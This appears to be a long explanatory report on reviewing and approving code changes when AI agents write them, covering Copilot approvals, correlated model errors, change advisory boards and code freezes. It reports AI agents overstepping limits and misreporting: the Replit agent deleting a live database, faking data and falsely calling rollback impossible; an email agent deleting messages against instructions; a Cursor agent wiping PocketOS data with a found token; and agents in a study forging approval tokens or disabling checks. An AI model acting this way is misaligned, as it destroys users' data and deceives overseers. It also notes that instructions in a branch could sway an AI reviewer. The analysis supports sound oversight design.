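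Finally, a team can set review effort by risk. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial of this approach at Meta, where a language model estimates how likely each change is to introduce a defect. The trial covered more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. For a randomly chosen group, Meta's system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code, and warned authors who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval or another way of resolving the risk. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

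Reviewers in that group commented more and authors revised more. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. However, the trial measured success by the same risk score that had selected the changes, not by failures in production. It also didn't separate agents' changes from people's, and a model trained on people's mistakes may be worse at recognising agents' mistakes.

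The trial added scrutiny to the top 5% of changes and left the rest alone. A team with too many agent changes also has to put less effort into reviewing the safe ones, and most reviewers seem willing. Once the tests pass, 74% of respondents would probably accept a low-risk cleanup by an AI without further explanation. It is harder to decide which changes are low-risk, since an agent can describe a change as a cleanup or a refactor when it is neither. The shop could start with a crude rule based on which files a change touches, so that any change to the checkout code goes to a reviewer who knows payments, however harmless the agent's description.

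## Can another AI system be the second reviewer?

On 1 September 2026, GitHub gave administrators the option of letting Copilot approve pull requests. Copilot was already doing more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Until then, though, its reviews were only comments, so they didn't count when a team required an approval.

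GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes a public preview feature, off by default, that lets Copilot submit approvals that count toward merging. When the feature is off, each Copilot review still assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment doesn't count toward merging.

Administrators control the feature at three levels. An enterprise can keep approvals off everywhere or let its organisations decide. An organisation can turn them on for all, some or none of its repositories, or let each repository's administrators choose. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. The online shop could let Copilot approve edits to its help pages but not to its payment code.

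If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, and the team can ask Copilot for another review. GitHub dismisses human approvals after new commits only if the team has turned that safeguard on.

The path limits matter partly because Copilot doesn't review every file. GitHub excludes dependency files such as package.json from Copilot's reviews, along with logs and one type of image. Since November, GitHub's review overview has listed the skipped files in one place, with the reasons. The shop should still keep dependency files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, because one line in them can bring a stranger's code into the checkout.

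### Can Copilot approve its own work?

GitHub's guides to Copilot's reviews and pull requests don't make clear whether Copilot can be the second reviewer of a pull request opened by its own coding agent. Since August, Copilot's automatic reviews of these pull requests have been full reviews rather than more limited checks. If a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval of such a pull request doesn't count, and GitHub requires "another reviewer" without specifying a person. The guide to approvals makes no exception for code that Copilot wrote. Read literally, the two rules would let Copilot give the approval that Ines Falk can't. The guides may omit a restriction, so a team should test this on a harmless repository before relying on either answer.

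If Copilot can do this, Falk could ask it for a thirty-second wait, have it approve the result, and merge without anyone else looking at the change.

Cursor, which sells a competing coding agent, evidently intends its approval agent to approve pull requests from its own cloud agent. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a customer, Reid_Greer, reported that the approval agent was refusing them. Cursor treated the refusal as a fault in its replies, and later announced a fix and asked whether clean pull requests from the cloud agent were "now auto-approved".

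Whether that is acceptable depends on what the team wants from a second reviewer. Joel Brandt can find mistakes in Falk's change and judge it independently of her, and he has the authority to accept any remaining risk for the shop. An AI reviewer is much better at finding mistakes than at filling the other two roles.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

The most detailed recent figures come from GitHub and cover its own product. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Copilot's three levels of review effort. At each level, Copilot gives the same change to several AI reviewers and combines their findings.

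| | Lite | Balanced (default) | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | Four, which vote | Three, plus one that checks their findings | Eight, plus one that checks their findings |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Average findings per review | Just over one | Just over one | About two |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

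GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests but tested Max only on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so Max's lead could be partly due to differences in the code reviewed.

Balanced had the lowest rate of false alarms, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. The extra reviewer helps avoid false alarms because it can look beyond the changed files. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled missing products. One wrong comment in four is tolerable for advice, though Falk can't correct a mistake by replying to it. Copilot doesn't process replies to its comments, and may repeat a dismissed comment the next time it reviews the pull request.

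False alarms can waste more effort when an expert has to rule out each one. Pogorelec also describes a Forescout study in which AI models searched existing networking software for security flaws. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and checking the results took about 80 more. Researchers confirmed 99 of the 312 distinct candidates.

For approvals, missed issues matter more. GitHub estimates that Balanced misses about 39% of issues, and any such estimate can only count issues that a person or tool eventually found. The figures also measure comments rather than approvals, so they don't show how often Copilot would approve a pull request that it should have stopped.

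None of this shows that Copilot is worse than Brandt. The reported results don't include human reviewers working on the same changes, and he might well catch fewer than 61% of the issues in a long pull request at the end of the week. Copilot no longer has its old size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines, whereas many people put off reviewing very large pull requests. An AI reviewer that costs about a dollar and takes four minutes is clearly worth having for finding mistakes. It's harder to say how much its review adds when another AI system has already written and checked the change.

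### What correlated mistakes cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same defects, the figure is higher:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of defects that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. At r = 0 the reviewers are independent, and at r = 1 they miss the same defects. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each reviewer misses 20% of defects and r is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%.

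| Correlation | Defects that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column is the most relevant to deciding whether to add a reviewer. In every row, each reviewer alone catches 80% of defects. But at a correlation of 0.8, the second reviewer catches only about one in six of the defects the first missed.

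So adding a mediocre but independent reviewer can catch more defects than adding a better one who tends to miss what the first misses. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of defects and Brandt misses half, independently of the first. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the second reviewer instead misses only 20%, but with a correlation of 0.8 to the first reviewer's misses, together they miss 16.8%. The same reasoning applies if the first "reviewer" is the coding agent checking its own work before it opens the pull request.

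Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. One proposal for making critical software reliable was to have several people write the same program separately, then take a vote among the programs' outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the main assumption behind this idea, that the versions would fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases two or more failed together, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict.

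Several students got the same inputs wrong without copying each other, because those inputs were harder to handle correctly. This would happen with any two reviewers, human or not, so even Falk and Brandt don't reach an r of zero. The question is whether r is further from zero for two language models, trained on much of the same text and code, than for two people.

### How far language models share mistakes

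Different AI models probably make correlated errors, though the evidence comes mostly from tasks other than code review. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data made almost no difference. The paper cites earlier work in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

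Putting 0.77, the average for the three models, directly into the formula would be a mistake. An unforeseeable event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they reason quite differently. A defect in a pull request is detectable, so reviewers' misses may overlap less. The three models are also old by now.

But newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also larger for more accurate models, which suggests that models' remaining mistakes become more alike as they improve.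 A team that pairs two of the best models should expect fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them will be shared by both models.

GitHub's tests give a rough idea of the overlap in code review itself. They used *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), a benchmark of 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. The benchmark draws on several sources to establish the correct findings. At a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs. The best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

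That gain is real but small. If each model missed 38.7% of critical bugs and their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 15%. The pair actually missed 33.8%, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.8. The true correlation may be considerably lower, because two models sharing $3 can each do less work than one model with the whole budget, and the step that combines their findings can discard correct ones. Even so, the result suggests that a model from another company is far from an independent reviewer.

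A model may also be too generous to work that resembles its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than others' even where people judged them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text had a stronger bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges also favoured answers from other models that made similar mistakes to theirs. Neither study tested pull request approval, where a failed test can contradict a model's favourable review. But both give a reason to expect a coding agent's mistakes to look more plausible to a similar model than to a person.

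### Ways to make the reviewer more independent

The obvious remedy is to review each change with a different model from the one that wrote it. The shop can't arrange this through Copilot's review settings, because GitHub chooses the mix of models and customers can't change it. Balanced reviews now use three models, so at least one probably differs from the one that wrote the change. Separate runs of the same model can also find different bugs, so a second run may still be useful.

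The way the reviewers' findings are combined also affects which defects get reported. In a Lite review, Copilot publishes a finding only if enough of its four reviewers report it, so it can drop a bug that only one of them notices. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 20% of defects. All four would miss only 0.16%, but requiring two reports would raise the loss to 2.7%. Voting reduces false alarms by discarding findings that few reviewers share, but a more independent reviewer is supposed to contribute such findings. Checking each finding separately, as Balanced and Max do, avoids some of this loss.

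A team can also give the reviewer different information from the author, since the two often work from the same files. GitHub recommends AGENTS.md for standing rules that apply to every AI tool in a repository, and Copilot's reviewer reads it too. If that file wrongly states that banks always answer within thirty seconds, the coding agent and the reviewer may both rely on that error, whichever models they use. The shop could instead give the reviewer Falk's original request, the new code and recent measurements from the live checkout, but not the coding agent's explanation. The reviewer would then have to work out for itself whether the change does what she wanted.

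The most promising option is a checker that doesn't work like a language model. Project C2, a service that AWS opened to selected customers in November 2026, combines language models with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements about how a system behaves. Brooker (2026) reports in *Project C2* that AWS tried the technique on 22 open-source projects and found more than 800 bugs. The bugs included race conditions, the kind of fault reviewers found in Torvalds's patches.

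Brooker explains why mathematics is well suited to such bugs. Paxos is a procedure that several computers use to agree on a value. When three computers run one round, their messages can arrive in more than 90,000 orders, and lost or repeated messages add many more. Neither a person nor a language model can think through every order, but a proof can cover them all, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the unusual order that causes a failure.

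AWS is describing a product it wants to sell, and Brooker's post gives neither a false-alarm rate nor an estimate of what the technique misses. A proof also can establish only the statement that somebody chose to prove. An automated reasoner might prove that the checkout never waits longer than thirty seconds for a bank, but not that thirty seconds is a sensible wait. If the coding agent also writes that statement, any misunderstanding it has of the request can end up in both the code and the proof.

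### Who accepts the risk?

A reviewer who approves a change takes responsibility for it as well as predicting that the code will work. Brandt may approve a change he knows is flawed because customers need the fix tonight and he is prepared to defend that choice. Copilot can estimate the risk, but the shop hasn't made it responsible for losses at the checkout and has no way to hold it accountable for them.

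If Copilot approves a change, the administrator who turned approvals on is the one who accepted the risk. As with SLSA's exception for trusted robots, that is reasonable only if she could roughly foresee what she was agreeing to, which is much easier for changes to the help pages than for changes to the checkout.

GitHub advises teams to "Supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review", because Copilot can miss problems. This advice is hard to reconcile with a feature used mainly to merge pull requests without human approval, unless teams reserve the feature for changes where a missed problem would do little harm.

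The author can also influence Copilot in a way that she can't influence Brandt, because Copilot reads its custom instructions and skills from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a way for teams to try out new review instructions before merging them, but it also lets Falk, or an agent working for her, rewrite Copilot's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is about to review. GitHub's guides don't explain what Copilot does if those instructions tell it to overlook a certain kind of problem. If they can sway its approval, a dishonest author could get a change approved without another person's help. The shop should at least keep instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve.

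### Three policies

A team can let AI systems approve low-risk changes, treat their reviews as advice, or insist on a human approval every time. (Some teams go further than any of these and merge with no human review at all.)

The case for letting AI approve low-risk changes is that human attention is scarce. If Brandt spends an hour a day approving corrections to help pages, he has an hour less for the payment code, and he may get used to clicking approve. Several products support this policy. GitHub's version relies on file paths. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, lets teams describe in plain language what makes a change risky and then set the highest level of risk it can approve automatically. In its example, database migrations and billing changes are high risk, and changes to only documentation or tests are low risk.

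The weak point is deciding which changes are low-risk. Even a change that affects only tests can be dangerous, though it doesn't alter the running system. An agent could loosen a test in one pull request, get automatic approval, and then open another containing a defect that the old test would have caught. If a language model rates the risk, one misjudgement can weaken both review and approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced an Adaptive setting that lets Copilot choose how deeply to review a pull request based on its complexity and risk. If Copilot mistakes a dangerous change for a routine one, the change gets the shallowest review as well as an easier approval. Limiting automatic approval by file path doesn't depend on that judgement.

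GitHub treats AI review as advice by default, which provides most of the detection benefit while leaving the decision to a human. But every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready to approve. If Brandt reads that first and then skims the code to confirm it, he will start to miss the same kinds of problems Copilot does, and the shop will lose much of the independence it was paying him for. He can avoid this by reading the change before Copilot's review, though GitHub's approval rules don't require him to.

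A strict human-approval rule is the easiest of the three to defend to an auditor, and the only one that keeps a second person involved in every change. The calculation above also supports it, since even a careless person can catch problems that would otherwise be missed if his mistakes are different enough. But this only works if he reads the change, which the rule can't ensure because it only requires him to click approve.

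A single policy for the whole codebase makes little sense because the stakes vary so much within it. For the shop's help pages, automatic approval within fixed paths seems fine. For the checkout, the argument for requiring a human reviewer is strong, but the number of required approvals no longer guarantees one. Requiring one approval used to mean that a colleague had agreed to the change. If the shop turns on Copilot's approvals for the checkout code and still requires only one, Copilot alone can satisfy the rule. Requiring two would make a colleague's approval necessary again, provided that no other AI reviewer can supply the second.

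## What is left for a change advisory board to decide?

Copilot and Joel Brandt assess a change mainly by its code. A change advisory board looks for conflicts that the code doesn't show, such as another team's plan to move the same database that night. Agents give the board more changes to consider and can fill in its forms in seconds.

### How a board works

Most boards follow some version of ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, which sorts changes into standard, normal and emergency. A standard change is routine and approved in advance, so nobody assesses it each time. Atlassian, which sells software for managing IT services, gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one.

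A normal change has no such approval, so someone has to assess it individually, in proportion to its risk. The board advises on the changes that could do the most damage. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university guide to the framework, notes that ITIL 4 encourages organisations to leave other decisions to peer reviewers or automated tests.

An emergency change can't wait for a meeting, usually because something important has already broken. Somebody with authority approves it quickly, and the full assessment comes afterwards.

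For a normal change, the proposer fills in a form. sysdesign-wiki's critical description of the practice, *CAB approval gate (anti-pattern)*, lists the form's contents as the intended change, a risk assessment, a plan for reversing the change and a proposed time. Boards commonly ask for test results too. Teams may also have to attend the meeting, as Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes.

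People who propose changes attend the board meeting because the form can't anticipate every question. Suppose Ines Falk wants to merge duplicate customer records on Tuesday night, and her form explains that she can restore a backup within an hour. Someone from the warehouse asks what would happen to orders placed during that hour. Falk may know the answer, or she may realise that her plan doesn't work. She has also committed, by proposing the change, to being awake on Tuesday night to fix any problems. An agent could answer the question too, but if its answer was wrong, the board would have to go to Falk anyway.

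### Does outside approval prevent failures?

The best-known evidence against boards is now seven years old. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) compared organisations that had a lightweight, clearly understood approval process with those that sent significant changes to a board or senior manager. The report describes six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals, but its two measures of approval were new that year, so the main results come from far fewer people.

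In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA's definition of performance includes speed, so this figure partly reflects the time spent waiting for a board. More importantly, the same survey found no evidence that outside approval reduces failures. DORA did find support for the idea that slow board approval could make things worse by leading teams to release larger, riskier batches less often.

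Earlier work by the same researchers points the same way. Kosli, a company that sells software for automating change records, quotes their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which found that external approval "had no correlation with change fail rate". (One sentence in the 2019 report mentions an earlier negative correlation, which would mean that boards went with fewer failures. It cites the same 2014 study that the report then cites for finding no benefit, so the wording is probably a slip.)

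Boards could still be useful despite these findings, which are correlations between survey answers. DORA itself points out that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so the failures could be causing the approvals. Boards are also common in banks and hospitals, which tend to have old systems that are hard to change safely. If those systems would otherwise fail more often, an equal failure rate could hide a real benefit. A failure rate also counts a brief glitch the same as a lost database, so a board that prevented one disaster in a thousand changes would barely affect it.

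Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a separate survey in which referring every change to a board was uncorrelated with failure rates or availability, but effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability. This is evidence against sending every change to a board, but not against sending it the few riskiest ones.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority looked at what boards actually did, in a review of more than a million changes that a sample of financial companies made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes reviewed, and some companies' boards had not rejected a single change, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, so some were presumably worth stopping, though the high approval rate could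 also mean that teams prepare carefully because they expect questions. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the regulator's suggestion that boards may act more as "flight control", which would mean that they keep changes from interfering with each other but do little to check that each one is safe.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, found that teams using more AI delivered more changes but had less stable releases. Instability was the second-largest effect measured, after individual effectiveness. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that the extra code can overwhelm manual review gates, and that change approval has to scale with it. In a worked example, a company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56 while its failure rate rises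 from 5% to 6%, which adds $344,000 a year in downtime costs.

More failures give a company a reason to want better checks, but these reports don't justify keeping the board, because a weekly meeting is one of the checks that can't keep up with the extra code.

### Twenty-four changes a week

A board that meets for two hours a week and spends five minutes on each change can consider 24 changes. If the company makes 500 changes a week, that is under 5% of them.

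Large companies were making too many changes for a board to review even before they had agents. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the companies in the British review made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019. That is about 670 a week, and a board that spent five minutes on each would need 56 hours. Companies coped because most of their changes never went to the board.

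A smaller company's board can quickly run short of time. Suppose the online shop makes 60 changes a week and its board considers ten of them, which takes 50 minutes. If agents triple the number of changes and the mix stays the same, the board has 30 to consider and needs two and a half hours. It can meet for longer, rush, let changes queue, or consider fewer of them. Letting changes queue produces the large batches that DORA warned about.

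There are signs that agents' changes are already queuing before they reach production. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million automated build and test runs and found that teams were writing far more code while fewer changes reached production. CircleCI, which sells tools meant to relieve this bottleneck, attributes it to validation, integration and recovery rather than to board meetings. But if a company fixes those problems, its change advisory board may well become the next bottleneck.

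### When an agent fills in the form

An agent can write a convincing risk assessment for almost any change, including a bad one. Boards used to learn something from how well a proposer had filled in the form. If she wrote "low risk" and left the reversal plan blank, she probably hadn't thought about how to undo the change, and the board could send her away to work it out. A careful two-page assessment took an afternoon, and it was hard to write one without noticing some of what could go wrong. An agent can produce those two pages in a minute, so the board can no longer take them as evidence that anyone thought about the risk.

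Many of the old forms were poor. A hurried engineer would copy last month's form and change the date. An agent can take the time to search the code for every program that reads the customer table, look up past failures and attach the test results. The board may well learn more from its form than it would have from Falk's.

That is a good reason to let agents write the forms, but it doesn't restore what the board used to learn from them. An agent's assessment is also likely to omit whatever the agent overlooked when it wrote the change. If the warehouse copies customer records every night using a program that isn't in the shop's repository, the agent may miss that program both times. The form will look complete, and a board member who would have questioned a form with little detail may approve the change.

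The board can ask for evidence that is harder to invent. Instead of a written plan to restore the backup, it can require a log, taken directly from the test system, that shows how long the restoration took in a rehearsal on a copy of the database. It can also ask Falk what would make her stop the merge halfway through. If she doesn't know, she isn't ready to run it on Tuesday night, even if the form is good.

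An agent shouldn't classify its own changes, because it could label one as standard or emergency and make it without the board assessing it first. A program can check whether a change fits an approved standard type, perhaps using an automated risk score, and the on-call engineer can decide whether there is an emergency.

### Approving a class of changes

If the board can't consider every change, it can decide what kinds of change an agent may make without asking. ITIL's standard changes already work this way, and service-management software can apply the decision automatically. In ServiceNow, a standard change skips both peer approval and board authorisation (*Change types*, updated March 2026). Atlassian describes automated checks that can also approve low-risk normal changes, and reports that some companies can automate as many as 70% of their standard changes.

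Reviewing classes of changes rather than single changes makes much better use of a meeting. In two hours, a board could spend half an hour on each of four classes, and if each class covers 50 changes a week, the board has dealt with 200 changes a week. A class deserves half an hour because a badly drawn one lets through the same mistake every time, whereas wrongly approving a single change lets through only one mistake.

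Database migrations, which change a database's structure or contents, are a hard case when an agent writes them. ServiceNow requires a standard change to be low-risk and frequent, with repeatable steps and a proven history of success. BMC, another software company, says ITIL describes a standard change as "well understood and fully documented".

The agent's procedure might meet those tests, because it backs up the data, tries the migration on a copy, applies it and checks the result every time. But the instructions it runs on the database determine the risk, and they differ from one migration to the next. Fifty successful migrations that each added a column are almost no evidence that the first one to delete a column will be safe.

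So "database migrations by the agent" can't be a standard change, but some narrower classes can.

| Migration | Could it be standard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add an empty, optional column | Yes, within limits | Existing programs can usually ignore it |
| Add an index, which speeds up searches | Perhaps, on small tables | Easy to remove, but building it can slow or block other work |
| Rename a column | No | Running programs may still use the old name |
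| Delete a column | No | Reversing it means recovering lost data |
| Merge duplicate customers | No | The rule for what counts as a duplicate needs judgement |

Even changes in the first class need limits. On some databases, adding a column requires a brief lock on the whole table. If a long report is already using the table, the migration waits for the report and every later request waits behind the migration, so adding a column that nobody uses yet can freeze the checkout. A stopping condition can prevent this by cancelling the migration if it doesn't get the lock within two seconds.

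The board would also have to decide how much history is enough. If 50 such migrations have run without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 without a failure, that upper bound drops to about 1%. Both figures assume that the next migration resembles the earlier ones, which is less certain if the vendor has since replaced the model behind the agent.

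The agent's permissions have to match the class, or the limits are only instructions the agent could break. Databases often bundle the right to add columns with the right to delete them, so the shop could keep the agent out of the live database and have a separate program apply its migrations. That program would check the commands in each migration, ignore the agent's description of them, and refuse anything outside the class.

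A full approval might let the agent add one optional column at a time, to tables below a certain size, up to five times a day. After any failed migration, the program would suspend the agent until a named person had investigated. The daily cap matters because individually harmless changes can add up. DORA suggested a similar limit in 2019, an automated check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs past a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

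If the shop adopts ServiceNow's workflow unchanged, classifying these migrations as standard changes removes the second person's approval as well as the board's. ServiceNow advises companies that replace board approval to write policies covering sabotage by privileged insiders as well as faulty code. The simplest such policy here is to keep requiring Brandt's approval on the pull request. Some migrations outside the class can also skip the board. For example, Brandt could authorise renaming a little-used column as a normal change after checking which programs use it.

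### Decisions that still need a meeting

DORA sees a continuing role for boards in coordinating teams, improving how they release software, and making business decisions that involve trade-offs. Software can take over some of the coordination. If a shared calendar lists the warehouse's nightly copy of customer records, the program that applies migrations can be set not to run at the same time. Someone still has to add the copy to the calendar, and a meeting with the warehouse team is a good way to learn that it exists.

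The trade-offs are harder to delegate. Suppose a new supplier would cut the cost of the shop's payment database by a third, but only if the shop moves before its busiest month. An agent could plan the move, rehearse it and estimate the chance of an outage. Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on how much lost business the shop can survive and who would be available to deal with angry customers. The heads of finance and customer support may disagree about that, and reading the pull request would do little to settle it.

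## Does a code freeze hold when the agent has only been told about it?

If the shop moves its payment database before its busiest month, it will want no other changes during that month. Normally it would announce a code freeze and trust everyone to respect it.

Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) write in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that freezes began as a way to stabilize software before a release, because faults were expensive to correct once it had shipped on tapes and discs. Meta, where they studied the practice, releases continuously. It instead freezes changes when an outage would affect unusually many users and, like GitLab, when few engineers are at work.

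### Why an announcement works on people

Suppose Ines Falk reads that nobody may deploy until 5 January. She knows why, so she can apply the rule to cases it doesn't mention, such as editing prices directly in the live database. If she breaks the freeze and the checkout fails, her colleagues will want an explanation. She is also likely to ask Joel Brandt before deleting a live table.

An agent can use the reason for the freeze if somebody includes it in the instructions, but it doesn't face the consequences that Falk does. It may also lack Falk's hesitation, because developers train and prompt agents to carry on. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI prompting guide's instruction to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". OpenAI credited this and similar reminders with an improvement of close to 20% on a coding test.

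### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app on Replit, where users describe what they want and an agent writes and runs the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes him on 17 July calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and lying about a test, and he then found that it had deleted his live database.

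Lemkin had imposed what he called a "code and action freeze". SFist (2025) also describes screenshots containing a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Fortune reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty, and violated instructions to wait for his approval. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked. (Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he ran the rollback himself.) Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

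On 20 July Lemkin tried to freeze changes again. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent broke his freeze within seconds. He later said he had told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". News reports often link that remark to the deletion, but The Register reports it alongside his complaint that the agent had invented a 4,000-record database of fictional people.

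Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this "unacceptable". Lemkin's posts and screenshots are good evidence that he declared a freeze, but they are not a complete log of the session, so they don't show whether his instruction was still in the model's input when it ran the deletion command.

The agent's claim that it panicked is much weaker evidence. A language model that is asked why it did something will write a plausible answer, and panic is a plausible reason for a person to delete a database. The agent was also wrong about the rollback. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent for an apology and said the one it wrote contained lies or half-truths. A log could confirm that some queries came back empty, but not that anything like panic followed.

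Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that the company was still building. Separating the databases matters most because it also protects customers who never declare a freeze. The planning-only mode is closer to what Lemkin had asked for, since it would let him discuss changes with the agent without the agent being able to make them.

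Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known more about AI, but that he would have challenged the agent's report of the damage.

### Two incidents from 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, which was much larger, it began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer.

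The software appears to have dropped Yue's rule about waiting when it condensed the session to fit the model's working memory. But when she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. If the rule had been dropped, that reply was misleading about what went wrong, unless the agent had recovered the rule by the time she asked.

The other incident happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings and payments. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the production database and its backups with one command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

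The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and "fixed" it by deleting the storage volume with a token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this. The company eventually recovered the data.

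PocketOS had no freeze in place, but it did have standing safety rules, and Crane's post says that the agent listed the ones it had violated. The Verge warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own report. It is easier to verify what the token could do than why the agent used it, and Crane himself put more weight on the surrounding systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his complaints that Railway didn't ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

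### How an instruction fails

**The freeze instruction can drop out of the working context.** A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may summarise the older parts of a long session. The summary can easily omit the freeze while keeping the task.

A model may also stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models, several of them from 2025. Each model read eight formatting rules, investigated a website fault, and later had to write a report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points in 73% of trials when the report came at the fifth turn, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth. The same model included a required incident number every time.

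At the twenty-fifth turn, the same model still obeyed a rule against the word "however" in every trial, so Gamage's conclusion that models stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements is too general. Compliance fell most for the prohibitions on bullet points and code blocks, which models naturally put in incident reports. Deploying finished work may be a similar habit for a coding agent, though Gamage tested only formatting rules. Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of these rules, however long the conversation.

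The recommended remedy is to restate the rule regularly, every seven to ten turns for the two models whose compliance faded most clearly. A team could also turn the freeze into something the agent must do, such as starting each step by stating when the freeze ends. This takes very little effort, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Instructions about things other than formatting can fade too. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after being told never to recommend anything above $50.

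**The freeze instruction conflicts with the task.** Falk may ask an agent on 18 December, two days before the freeze, to get a new discount feature live. If the work runs into the freeze, the agent has been told both to finish the task and not to deploy.

Lee and colleagues tested conflicts of this kind. In one of their three tasks, an agent had to deploy version 4.2.0 of a program to production, which required an approval token that the release manager hadn't issued. The agent could deploy it only by creating the token itself or disabling the check, and the right response was to stop and report. Across all three tasks, four models broke the documented rule in 29.2% of runs. They then added an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, and repeated a similar one up to six times when the agent tried to stop. The violation rate rose to 58.3% overall, and from zero to 27.1% for the one commercial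 model.

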